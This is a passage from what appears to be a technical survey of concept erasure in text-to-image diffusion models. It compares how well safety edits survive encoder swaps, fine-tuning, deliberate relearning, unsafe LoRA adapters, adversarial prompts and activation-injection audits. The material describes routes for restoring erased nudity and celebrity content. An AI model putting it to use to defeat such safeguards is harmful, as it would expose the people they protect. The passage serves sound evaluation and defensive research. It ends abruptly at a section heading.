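Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editing model, processes the picture and the instruction together through a vision-language encoder. Hou and colleagues had this encoder judge whether the requested edit would be safe before the model started generating. They describe the added time as negligible because the check reuses calculations the encoder has already made. On 1,054 test pictures, the check reduced the share of requests that produced a valid and highly harmful edit from 90.3% to 61.7%.

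UVR, which did best in the comparison of erasure methods, acts on the output while it forms. A developer first generates a few unsafe pictures, marks the unsafe regions and stores the model's internal features for those regions as a set of anchors A. During generation, UVR compares the features O(h, w) at each position of the new picture with the anchors:

M(h, w) = 1 if (1/|A|) · Σ_{a∈A} O(h, w)·a/√D ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

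D is the number of features and τ is a threshold. UVR merges the marked positions into connected regions, then weakens their attention to the text and the reference image and strengthens their attention to safe parts of the output. It can also add noise in the early steps. Like IRECE, it clears a region regardless of where the content came from, but it finds the region by its appearance rather than by the concept's name, so it doesn't need cross-attention maps.

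On the adversarial set, UVR reduced unsafe pictures from 449 to 97 (78%) with text and from 402 to 151 (62%) with reference pictures. Yang, Li and colleagues report an "erase rate" of 91% for text, but they calculate it as one minus the share of unsafe outputs, so the unedited model would already score 57%.

UVR adds modestly to generation time and memory use. Generation took 25 seconds for unsafe pictures and 21 seconds for safe ones, compared with 19 seconds without UVR, and used about 3 megabytes of extra memory. On 100 ordinary edits, the results scored 25.85 for how well they matched the instruction, almost the same as the unedited model's 25.89. But UVR can't take context into account, so Yang, Li and colleagues recommend adding human oversight or context-aware moderation for medical, artistic and journalistic pictures.

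## Tests that change encoders, adapters or weights

Anyone who downloads a model can replace its text encoder, add an adapter or retrain it, as well as give it unusual inputs. Whether a safety control still works after such a change depends on which part of the model contains the control and which part the user changed.

### Moving a safe encoder to another model

Zhang and colleagues tested how well an edited encoder works when several models share it. They took an encoder retrained with AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to prevent nudity and loaded it, without further training, into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two community fine-tunes, DreamShaper and Protogen. They then attacked each model with UnlearnDiffAtk.

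| Model | Attack success, own encoder | Attack success, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 16.70 | 19.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |

AdvUnlearn's encoder worked as well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as on version 1.4, the model it was trained for, but on DreamShaper more than 60% of attacks still succeeded. Image quality also suffered more on the two fine-tuned models. The attacks may have succeeded because DreamShaper's denoiser has different weights and so a different h*, TEA's function for the probability that an embedding yields the concept. AdvUnlearn moved forbidden prompts to embeddings that version 1.4's denoiser turns into harmless pictures, but another denoiser may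 draw nudity from some of them. An attack rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to how the same encoder will perform on models derived from that one.

### Putting the original encoder back

AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, so putting the original encoder back into Stable Diffusion 1.4 restores all the original weights, and attack success returns to 100%. No study described here tests this replacement separately, so the conclusion is inferred from the identical weights, but that inference is very secure.

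The argument is weaker if a developer then trains the denoiser together with the edited encoder. The original encoder might fit the retrained denoiser less well, and only a test could show how much of the concept came back.

### HiRM and models with two encoders

HiRM, the method introduced in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, edits only the CLIP encoder. For prompts that name the concept, it minimises

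(1/n) · Σ ‖h_i − k·r_i‖²

where h_i is the encoder's final output for token i, r_i is a target vector and k sets the target's length. Training changes only the encoder's first block. One version, HiRM-R, uses random targets. The other, HiRM-S, uses meaningful ones, such as the output for "painting" when the concept is Van Gogh's style. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 78.17% of the time against the original model, 22.54% against HiRM-R and 19.01% against HiRM-S.

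The researchers then loaded the HiRM-R encoder into FLUX.1 [dev], which also reads the prompt through T5. They tested it alone and with three edits to the denoiser: ESD, EraseAnything and CA (concept ablation, which trains the model to treat a concept as a more general one). The table shows how often NudeNet found nudity. Ring-A-Bell has three sets of adversarial prompts, so its results are shown as ranges.

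| Denoiser edit | Ring-A-Bell | Ring-A-Bell, with HiRM-R | I2P | I2P, with HiRM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.37–88.42% | 37.89–44.21% | 4.49% | 3.23% |
| ESD | 32.63–41.05% | 4.21–12.63% | 2.93% | 2.51% |
| EraseAnything | 24.21–29.47% | 1.05–3.16% | 2.64% | 1.57% |
| CA | 6.32–11.58% | 2.11–3.16% | 1.83% | 1.11% |

On its own, HiRM-R cut nudity by about half on the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts and by 28% on I2P's ordinary user prompts. Half is a large reduction for an edit to CLIP, which gives FLUX.1 only a single summary vector, while T5 supplies the sequence of text vectors that takes part in attention. Part of the reason may be that Ring-A-Bell uses a CLIP encoder to build its prompts, so they may depend on CLIP more than ordinary prompts do. For comparison, TEA cut attack success by 82% when it covered all three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

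Combining HiRM-R with a denoiser edit usually worked better than either alone, though with CA the rate on MMA prompts rose from 3.20% to 4.40%. The results also indicate that if a user restored the original CLIP encoder but left the ESD edit in the denoiser, nudity on Ring-A-Bell would return to between 33% and 41%, still less than half the unedited model's rate.

Combining edits can also harm other content. The researchers paired HiRM-S, trained against nudity, with SPEED, a U-Net edit that had removed 50 celebrities. Those 50 stayed erased, but a classifier's accuracy on the celebrities the model was meant to keep fell from 88.48% to 79.30%.

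### Why a concept is harder to isolate in T5

Each position in CLIP's text encoder takes in information only from the words before it, while each position in T5's encoder takes in information from the words on both sides. T5's developers also trained it to fill in passages they had removed from texts, which encourages the network to store information about a word in the vectors of its neighbours. In T5, information about a concept named by one word therefore spreads across the whole sequence, and remains in the other vectors after an edit that changes only that word's vector. This happens to some extent even in CLIP, as Farashah and colleagues showed when they aligned only the words that name the concept.

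Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, compared T5's vector for the single word "nude" with those of more than 30,000 vocabulary entries. The closest matches were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Several erasure methods use such similarities to choose which concepts to protect, and with T5 the choice would be close to arbitrary. The experiment shows that T5's vectors for isolated words are unreliable. This is consistent with meaning being spread over the sentence, but the experiment doesn't measure the spread.

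T5's output in FLUX is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's (256 × 4,096 numbers compared with 77 × 768). Fan and colleagues consider it too large for methods that search for adversarial prompts during training. They also tried blocking the image's attention to the position of the forbidden word, which removed the concept for simple prompts but failed when the wording changed slightly.

### HiRM's results on two visual probes

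HiRM's results on two probes from Lu and colleagues seem to contradict the structural argument. In one probe, the edited model completes a picture that the original model began. The other adds noise to the latent during generation. Both supply or disturb visual information, which an encoder edit doesn't act on directly. Yet a classifier recognised the erased objects in only 9.4% of the completed pictures and 7.0% of those made with added noise, compared with 42.7% and 21.9% for UCE, which edits the denoiser's cross-attention.

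HiRM leaves every weight in the denoiser unchanged, so these low rates can't mean that the denoiser has lost the concepts. More likely, a prompt was supplied with the unfinished picture and passed through the edited encoder. Guidance would then pull the picture towards whatever the altered embedding represents at every remaining step. In another of the paper's object tests, HiRM-S used "Elephant" as its target. If the same kind of target was used here, the denoiser would have been drawing an elephant over a half-formed church.

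This is an inference, because the paper doesn't specify the prompt. It fits the results of Weng and colleagues, who found that adding even the word "image" to an empty prompt weakened the effect of an inverted latent. It is also compatible with AdvUnlearn's failure to stop inverted latents, because each of those latents encoded a particular picture, whereas much of how an unfinished picture turns out still depends on the text.

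Repeating the probes with the original encoder's embedding would test the explanation. If it is right, the recovery rate should rise to the unedited model's rate, which the published table doesn't give. The figures for the other methods come from Lu and colleagues' own runs, so small differences between HiRM and those methods mean little.

The probes show that an encoder edit can affect some visual inputs when they come with a prompt that names the concept. They provide less evidence about cases where the user leaves the prompt empty or describes something else.

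### Erased concepts that return by accident

Developers and users often fine-tune a downloaded model to improve it or teach it something new. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this can unintentionally undo the erasure of a concept, an effect the paper calls concept resurgence.

The researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in four separate tasks: removing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object, and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen pictures from the same domain, such as pictures of other celebrities after erasing the 100. The table shows how often a classifier or vision-language model found the erased content before and after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

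| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
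| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

SDD trains the model to treat a prompt for the concept like an empty prompt, and SalUn retrains the weights that matter most for the concept. Resurgence is clearest where the erasure had worked well. EraseDiff had removed the three kinds of object almost completely, and fine-tuning on other objects brought them back in nearly every image. SalUn's results for objects and unsafe content are weaker evidence, because SalUn had barely suppressed either before fine-tuning.

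UCE was very stable for celebrities and objects. For unsafe content, its rate hardly changed, but it was already 64.9% before fine-tuning, so the edit had little effect to begin with. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE is stable because it maps a concept's words directly to something more general. When they fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, which hold UCE's edit, the resurgence was about as small as when they fine-tuned the whole denoiser. The edit's stability therefore can't be explained only by training concentrating on other weights.

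The paper calls the fine-tuning pictures "seemingly unrelated", which is a slight overstatement. Portraits of other celebrities, presumably captioned with their names, train the same skill that the erasure suppressed. The results are still worrying, because someone who wants a model to draw more celebrities would fine-tune it on such pictures. But they don't show that fine-tuning on landscapes would bring back an erased face.

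After fine-tuning, the erased content sometimes appeared when the prompt hadn't asked for it. For example, a model from which automobiles had been erased could produce one when asked for an airplane, which it was supposed to keep. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all did this in at least one test with objects.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a linear denoiser that predicts the noise as W·x_t, where

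x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise and α_t sets how much of the picture remains at step t. P_C is the projection onto the directions that carry the erased concept, so successful erasure means P_C·W = 0. They prove that the fine-tuning gradient's component in the erased directions is at least 2√(1 − α_t)·√γ, where γ measures the overlap between the fine-tuning data and the erased concept. They conclude that any overlap brings some of the concept back.

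The model doesn't support that conclusion well. The gradient of the squared error is 2·E[(W·x_t − ε)·x_tᵀ]. Projecting it onto the erased directions removes the term with W and leaves

P_C·∇L = −2√(1 − α_t) · P_C

This expression has no term for the fine-tuning pictures. Random noise has a component in every direction, so any training set would change the weights in the erased directions, even one unrelated to the concept. The linear model therefore can't explain why some pictures restore a concept and others don't.

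None of the seven methods is an encoder edit. Fine-tuning often changes the denoiser but not the text encoder, in which case an encoder edit would stay in place. HiRM gives some support for this. It combined its edited encoder with a U-Net carrying LoRA weights that improve the look of images, and erased objects such as dogs stayed absent while cats and lakes still appeared. But the paper gives only example images for this test, and the LoRA weights were not trained on anything close to the erased concept.

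### Deliberate relearning

Someone who wants an erased concept back can train the model specifically to restore it. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used such training to test whether ESD and UCE remove a concept or only suppress it. They erased ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then retrained the edited models either on example pictures of the object or with ESD's training objective reversed. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten.

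| Stage | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.88% | 74.88% |
| After erasure | 0.48% | 11.24% |
| After retraining on example pictures | 46.98% | 58.25% |
| After retraining with the reversed objective | 76.68% | 48.80% |

Every average rose sharply. In a timing test on one object, each kind of retraining took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. The UCE figure for the reversed objective comes from the paper's table, whose rows average 48.80%, although the paper's text gives 59.03%.

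UCE, the most stable method under accidental fine-tuning, was not robust when the training targeted the erased concept, though results varied widely by object. Retraining on example pictures raised recognition of chain saws from 0% to 98.50% but lowered recognition of golf balls from 68.50% to 15.00%. UCE had hardly erased golf balls before this retraining, which its average after erasure does not show.

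Liu and Zhang interpret the recovery as evidence that the edited models still held the concepts. The objection to the tests with learned embeddings and inverted latents applies here too, because the example pictures may have supplied the concepts, and the study had no comparison model that had never been trained on them.

The reversed objective could have avoided this problem, because it needs no example pictures. But the paper is unclear about where the objective's training signal comes from. The text describes signals inside the edited model, while the formula's notation points to the original model's weights. If the original model supplied the signal, the test copied the concept back from outside the edited model, and we would expect accuracy to return almost exactly to its original level.

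The results for artistic styles are harder to use. The original model's similarity score for Caravaggio was 0.226, while an ESD-edited model retrained on example pictures scored 0.971. A score so far above the original's is a sign that the images or the measure had changed in some way beyond restoring the style. Two of the averages in the UCE table also don't match the rows above them.

A person who has the weights and suitable pictures can get the content back with little effort. For safety, this matters more than whether the model retained the content or learns it again.

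### Meta-unlearning

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, tried to make erased concepts harder to relearn. They argue that these concepts come back easily because the model keeps related harmless ones, such as skin when the erased concept is nudity. Their method simulates fine-tuning during erasure and adjusts the weights so that the simulated fine-tuning works poorly.

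Let L_F be the model's training loss on pictures of the erased concept and L_R its loss on pictures that it should still be able to produce. For a small simulated training step of size τ, the added objective is approximately

−L_F + τ·‖∇L_F‖² + τζ·(∇L_F · ∇L_R)

Minimising the first term keeps the model bad at generating the erased concept. The second term makes the gradient small, so relearning starts slowly. The third pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, with ζ setting how strongly. Any step towards relearning the erased concept should then damage the related harmless ones, an effect Gao and colleagues call self-destruction.

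The tests covered both accidental return and deliberate relearning. The table shows the share of images with nudity for Stable Diffusion 1.4, before fine-tuning and after the longest runs on harmless and harmful pictures. "Meta" marks models trained with the extra objective. RECE extends UCE by repeatedly searching for embeddings the edit has missed.

| Erasure method | Before | Before, meta | After harmless pictures | Same, meta | After harmful pictures | Same, meta |
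|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD outside cross-attention, mild | 6.34% | 0.00% | 14.79% | 4.23% | 34.51% | 26.06% |
| ESD outside cross-attention, strong | 3.52% | 0.00% | 6.34% | 2.82% | 33.80% | 26.76% |
| ESD on all U-Net weights | 6.34% | 0.00% | 14.79% | 5.63% | 55.63% | 33.10% |
| SDD | 1.41% | 0.00% | 18.31% | 7.75% | 54.23% | 48.59% |
| UCE | 16.90% | 1.41% | 26.76% | 4.23% | 36.62% | 25.35% |
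| RECE | 4.93% | 4.23% | 7.75% | 5.63% | 22.54% | 13.38% |

Fine-tuning the ordinary erased models on harmful pictures brought back much more nudity than fine-tuning them on harmless ones. Meta-unlearning lowered every nudity rate, but some of that difference existed before fine-tuning. With the mild version of ESD, harmful fine-tuning raised the rate by 28 percentage points without meta-unlearning and by 26 with it. For UCE, the rise was larger with meta-unlearning, at 24 points compared with 20. The rise was much smaller with meta-unlearning only for ESD on all weights and RECE.

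The method was better at preventing removed concepts from returning by accident. After fine-tuning on harmless pictures, no meta-unlearned model exceeded 7.75%, and the increase for UCE fell from about 10 points to 3. The loss in image quality was modest. FID worsened by at most 1.6 points for four of the six unlearning methods and improved for the other two.

The evidence for self-destruction consists of example pictures. During harmful fine-tuning of a UCE-based model, the prompt "woman" at first produced images with no human features. A human figure returned over the next few training steps, though in poor quality, so the damage may only delay someone who keeps training. Meta-unlearning also gave little extra protection against adversarial prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 64.79% of the time against RECE alone and 62.68% against RECE with meta-unlearning.

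### Safeguards on a model with an unsafe adapter

Users can add content to a model without training it themselves by downloading an adapter that someone else has trained from a public model hub. Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, tested safeguards on FLUX.1 [dev] with a LoRA adapter made to produce nudity. The table shows how often NudeNet found nudity in the images and how often the vision-language model Qwen-VL judged them unsafe. MCE, an erasure method, and FlowEdit, an image-editing method, are included for comparison.

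| Safeguard | NudeNet, I2P | NudeNet, SneakyPrompt | Qwen-VL, I2P | Qwen-VL, SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 81.5% | 8.1% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 59.4% | 81.0% | 9.8% | 59.0% |
| FlowEdit | 57.3% | 80.5% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| EraseAnything | 54.9% | 73.0% | 8.9% | 54.0% |
| UCE | 53.8% | 75.0% | 9.0% | 56.0% |
| MCE | 47.2% | 72.5% | 9.0% | 57.0% |
| Attention modulation | 39.6% | 70.5% | 1.7% | 48.0% |

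With the adapter in place, ESD, UCE and EraseAnything made almost no difference on I2P. In tests by Yang, Li and colleagues on the same base model without an unsafe adapter, these methods cut nudity by 58% to 77%. The two studies used different prompts and detector settings, and Azam and colleagues didn't test the safeguards without the adapter, so the adapter's exact effect is unknown. Still, test settings alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

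A LoRA adapter can restore content that an edit to the denoiser erased. It adds its own weights to the model's, giving W + α·BA, where B and A are small matrices and α sets the adapter's strength. The erasure stays in W, but the adapter's developer has trained BA to produce the content anyway. EraseAnything has a further weakness because it delivers its erasure as LoRA weights, which a user can leave out unless the model's developer merges them into the model before release.

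The best result in the table comes from Azam and colleagues' own method, which acts during generation. At each step, it reads the model's attention patterns Φ and looks for new patterns φ that minimise

E(φ) + λ·R(φ) + (1/η)·D(φ‖Φ)

E measures the distance from a safe reference pattern, R measures how closely φ matches patterns that a classifier has learned to associate with unsafe images, and D keeps φ close to the original. The weights λ and η set the balance among these terms. The model then repeats the step with the new patterns. Because the method examines what the whole model is doing, including the adapter, it doesn't depend on an earlier edit surviving the adapter.

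The method reduced nudity on I2P by 30% relative to the model with no safeguard, without lowering the CLIP score. But NudeNet still found nudity in about two fifths of the images, and on the adversarial SneakyPrompt set the method was only slightly better than MCE. The two detectors also disagree widely. With no safeguard, NudeNet flagged 56.3% of I2P images and Qwen-VL only 8.1%, so the improvement looks modest or very large depending on the detector.

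Azam and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may miss unsafe patterns it hasn't learned, and that an attacker who studies it could find gaps. They also assume that the model's operator wants the safeguard to work. Like other controls that act during generation, the classifier therefore suits a company that hosts the model, including one that lets customers load their own adapters.

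## Tests that look inside the edited model

An edited model that no longer draws a church may have lost what it learned about churches, or the edit may only steer it away from drawing them. These cases are hard to distinguish by testing outputs, because the learned embedding, reference picture or fine-tuning images used in a test can supply part of the concept. For more evidence, one study applies several unrelated kinds of probe to the same edited models, and another compares the activations (the numbers passed between layers as a model runs) of the original and edited models.

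### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues distinguish guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal. The difference is easiest to see in a standard identity for the direction in which a diffusion model moves a latent z when it has a prompt c:

∇ log p(z | c) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(c | z)

The first term on the right pulls z towards plausible pictures, and the second pulls it towards pictures that fit the prompt. Avoidance changes the second term, so the word "church" no longer leads to churches, but pictures of churches are still plausible under p(z). Removal lowers p(z) itself around those pictures, so the model has trouble producing a church whatever input it is given.

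If an edited model draws a tidy landscape in response to "church", it may have lost the concept or may only be avoiding it. The picture alone doesn't show which, because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a diffusion model also draws something coherent in response to a meaningless string of letters. An edit to the text encoder can only cause avoidance, since it leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. It is still an open question whether edits to the denoiser remove the concept or only cause the model to avoid it.

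Lu and colleagues tested seven such edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. They include both versions of ESD: ESD-x, which fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which fine-tunes the rest of the U-Net. Three other methods have not come up so far. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on pictures of the concept, minimising

−‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c)‖²

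so the model gets steadily worse at recovering those pictures from noise. The loss has no lower limit, and the training has to stop early or it ruins the whole model. The task vector method first fine-tunes a copy to draw the concept more readily, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model against them.

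The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased object under each probe. The last column gives the same measure for concepts each model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embeddings | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
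| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The unedited model scored about 78% on the same objects, so that is roughly the ceiling.

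### Learned embeddings and the cost of resisting them

With ordinary prompts, ESD-x and ESD-u look almost equally good. With learned embeddings, ESD-x fails 65.9% of the time and ESD-u, the deeper edit, fails 31.8% of the time. This is the closest comparison of two edit placements within one method, because both versions share a training objective and Lu and colleagues trained them for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. The deeper edit does almost no extra damage to unrelated concepts, where the two versions differ by less than one percentage point.

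UCE, which changes only the matrices that read the text, reaches 71.2%, close to the ceiling. Like Weng and colleagues' benchmark, the test includes no figure for the same embeddings on the unedited model.

STEREO and gradient ascent resist learned embeddings far better, with recovery rates of 6.3% and 0.6%, but they also do the most harm to other concepts. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only about 52% of the pictures from these two methods, compared with 75.0% for UCE. General damage can't explain all of this resistance, because the loss is concentrated on the erased concept. If gradient ascent had made the model equally worse at drawing everything, the recovery rate should have fallen by about a third, as the rate for unrelated concepts did, but it fell to nearly zero.

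It is less clear whether this loss of image quality is unavoidable. *SuMa* (2025) also found that STEREO withstands learned embeddings but lowers image quality. SuMa's own method maps the directions that represent a narrow concept onto those of a similar concept, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. The paper reports that this method is about as robust as STEREO and better balances erasing the concept with keeping the rest of the model useful.

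### Inpainting, unfinished pictures and added noise

In the inpainting probe, the edited model fills in a square missing from the middle of a picture of the erased concept. The classifier recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. These numbers are little evidence about the edits, because the hole covers only about a fifth of the picture. Most of what the classifier receives is the original, and filling the hole with plain grey might have scored nearly as well.

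The CLIP similarity between the concept's name and the filled square alone is a more useful measure. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.8 for ESD-x, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. The task vector method, which had resisted learned embeddings, scored 25.9 and could still fill in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

The completion probe is stricter. The original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finishes the picture. ESD-x did much worse when the original model ran 10 steps instead of 5, rising from 37.8% to 54.8%, while ESD-u rose only from 32.5% to 36.9%. This is probably because the rough layout of a picture forms early, and after that ESD-x's edit to the layers that take in the text has less influence, whereas ESD-u changed layers that process the picture itself at every step.

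STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. It was trained against hostile prompts but not half-finished pictures, so its resistance depends partly on the kind of input, as AdvUnlearn's did. Lu and colleagues write that RECE also seemed to have destroyed the concept until they tested it with visual probes. Their table doesn't support this, because RECE had already failed with 58.2% of the learned embeddings.

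An unfinished picture of a church contains some information about a church. But the model edited with gradient ascent completed only 3.2% of the same unfinished pictures, so the pictures weren't enough by themselves and the other models must have contributed something. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because gradient ascent trains a model to fail on exactly these pictures, and a model that had never seen a church might do better.

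The last probe adds extra random noise after each denoising step, which lets the latent move further from its usual path. It needs no example pictures or optimised input, yet it brought back the erased object in 21.9% to 30.7% of cases for UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u.

Much of that increase may come from repeated attempts. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures at different noise levels and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the noise probe on 67 combinations of concept and erasure method and found the concept in 4% of cases with one picture per prompt and in 39% with the best of 24. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the randomness of a standard sampler already gave 13.0% for ESD-u and 20.4% for ESD-x, so the extra noise accounts for only part of the effect.

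They also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that the edited model retains some trace of the concept. And random noise gives almost any picture some tiny chance of appearing, so the result does not show how much of the concept a model has retained.

### How well the two categories fit

If an edit only disrupts guidance, guidance from another source should restore the concept. The final version of the study tests this by training a small classifier on latents and using its gradient to steer generation towards the concept. This recovered traces of the concept even in some models that had withstood other probes. The test is sensible, but the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so some of those traces may come from the classifier rather than the edited model.

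Lu and colleagues also looked at what models generate in place of the concept as an edit gets stronger. Models edited with gradient ascent or the task vector method tended to settle on one nearby substitute. The researchers expect this from removal, because the prompt still steers generation towards that region. Models edited with either version of ESD drifted towards varied, unrelated pictures. The researchers acknowledge that a consistent substitute can be a misleading sign of removal, because avoidance can produce one too. UCE, for instance, allows the replacement to be specified explicitly.

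They conclude that most current methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is strong for UCE and ESD-x, because several independent probes bring the concept back at high rates. Low rates are harder to interpret, because avoidance alone can produce them on the completion and noise probes, where HiRM, the encoder edit, scored below 10%. The case that gradient ascent removes the concept therefore rests on its low rates across all the probes, including learned embeddings, and not on any single probe.

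The ten objects and three styles are also a narrow sample. Lu and colleagues didn't test broader ideas such as violence, which matter more for safety and may not have a single region of pictures to remove.

### How SAE-Audit compares two models

Shi and colleagues looked at activations directly. At each position in the image grid, a layer of the U-Net produces a vector h of up to 1,280 numbers. Single numbers in it are hard to interpret because each one takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites h as a combination of a few learned directions, called features:

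z = TopK(ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e))

ĥ = W_d·z + b_d

The code z has several thousand entries, one per feature, and TopK sets all but the few dozen largest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to keep the reconstruction ĥ close to h. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something more specific than a single number in h does.

Shi and colleagues trained these autoencoders only on activations from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that the edits couldn't influence the features. They then used them to read both models. The test prompts came in pairs that differed only in the concept, such as the same street scene with a cat or a dog. For each feature, they averaged the difference between the two prompts, giving μ_N in the original model and μ_E in the edited one, and calculated how much of it had survived:

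R = sign(μ_N)·μ_E / |μ_N|, limited to values between 0 and 1

A feature with a difference of 2.0 in the original model and 0.3 in the edited one has R = 0.15, so the edit suppressed most of the feature's response to the concept.

Other researchers also measure erasure by internal features. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), for example, proposes two scores for how precisely an edit changes them. But a weaker response inside the model doesn't show whether the concept can return. SAE-Audit, a method from Shi and colleagues, tests this by adding a signal to the edited model's activations during generation. The signal consists of the original model's values for about 30 strongly suppressed features. The test doesn't change the prompt or the weights. It uses the same signal for every test prompt, so the signal can't encode one particular picture the way an inverted latent can. The method requires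 access to the internals of both models, so it is a tool for auditors and doesn't represent what users of a hosted service could do.

Adding any strong signal might disturb an edit, so the study includes several controls. The main control puts the same values on randomly chosen features. A second uses features that the edit had left intact, and a third uses the signal for a different concept. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered only if the real signal beat the random one in a statistical test and by at least 20 percentage points.

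### Recovery by concept

The study covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods, or 78 combinations. It excluded 11 because the edit had not suppressed the concept reliably enough to audit, which left 67. Seven of the 11 used the SPEED method.

Shi and colleagues ran every audit twice, once with each of two rules for choosing the layers that receive the signal. One rule picks layers where the concept's effect is most consistent across prompts, and the other picks layers where the effect is largest relative to background activity. The table gives the number of combinations in which the concept came back.

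| Kind of concept | Combinations audited | Recovered, consistency rule | Recovered, size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| Characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The controls support the idea that the choice of features matters. Under the size rule, the real signal brought back the concept in 40% of pictures on average, compared with 2% for random features and 4% for another concept's signal. Under the consistency rule, the suppressed features brought it back in 22% of pictures and the intact ones in 4%.

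For cats, the better of the two rules gave 74% for ESD-x, 76% for UCE, 72% for SPEED, 62% for MACE and 81% for a method called SDErasure. All five edits change only cross-attention layers. ESD-u, which does not change those layers, gave 10%. For each combination, the paper's main table reports whichever rule did better on the test results, which overstates the audit's performance. With the other rule, SDErasure's result drops from 81% to 6%.

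The sparse signal recovered little of most styles and characters. It never brought back Monet's style, and its rate for Pikachu was at most 25%. Its five successes with styles all involve Seurat. In the same study, a cruder signal, the plain average difference between the two kinds of prompt, brought back Monet's brushwork in 88% of pictures from the ESD-u model, so the sparse signal's low rates are not evidence that edits remove styles more thoroughly. Learned embeddings succeeded in 66% of cases across the 67 combinations, compared with 21% for the sparse signal under the consistency rule. Shi and colleagues state that an audit that fails to recover a concept never proves that the concept is gone.

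Some of the successes are weaker than the detection rates indicate. Under the size rule, bicycles returned in 100% of pictures for all five methods audited, but the prompts had asked for a person with a bicycle. The person was visible in only 1% of the results because repeated bicycle frames had filled the image. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to their classifier's options for Seurat, the rate for ESD-x dropped from 94% to 19%, because the signal had restored a surface of dots more than the painter's way of composing a scene.

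They also repeated one audit, cats erased with UCE, on new scenes with every choice fixed in advance. The signal produced a detectable cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for the random signal and 21 for the original model. The first audit had reached 76%, but it used only prompts on which the original model had already succeeded. Measured against the original model's 21, the new result is about 33%, which is below the study's threshold for recovery. Human judges were more favourable. In a sample of 20 pictures made with the real signal, they found both a recognisable cat and the requested scene in 10, compared with 1 of 20 for the random signal.

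In a trial on FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version of FLUX, the erased dog breed appeared in 11 of 48 pictures with the real signal and 8 of 48 with the random one. That difference is too small to show that the method works on transformer models.

### What the injected signal supplies

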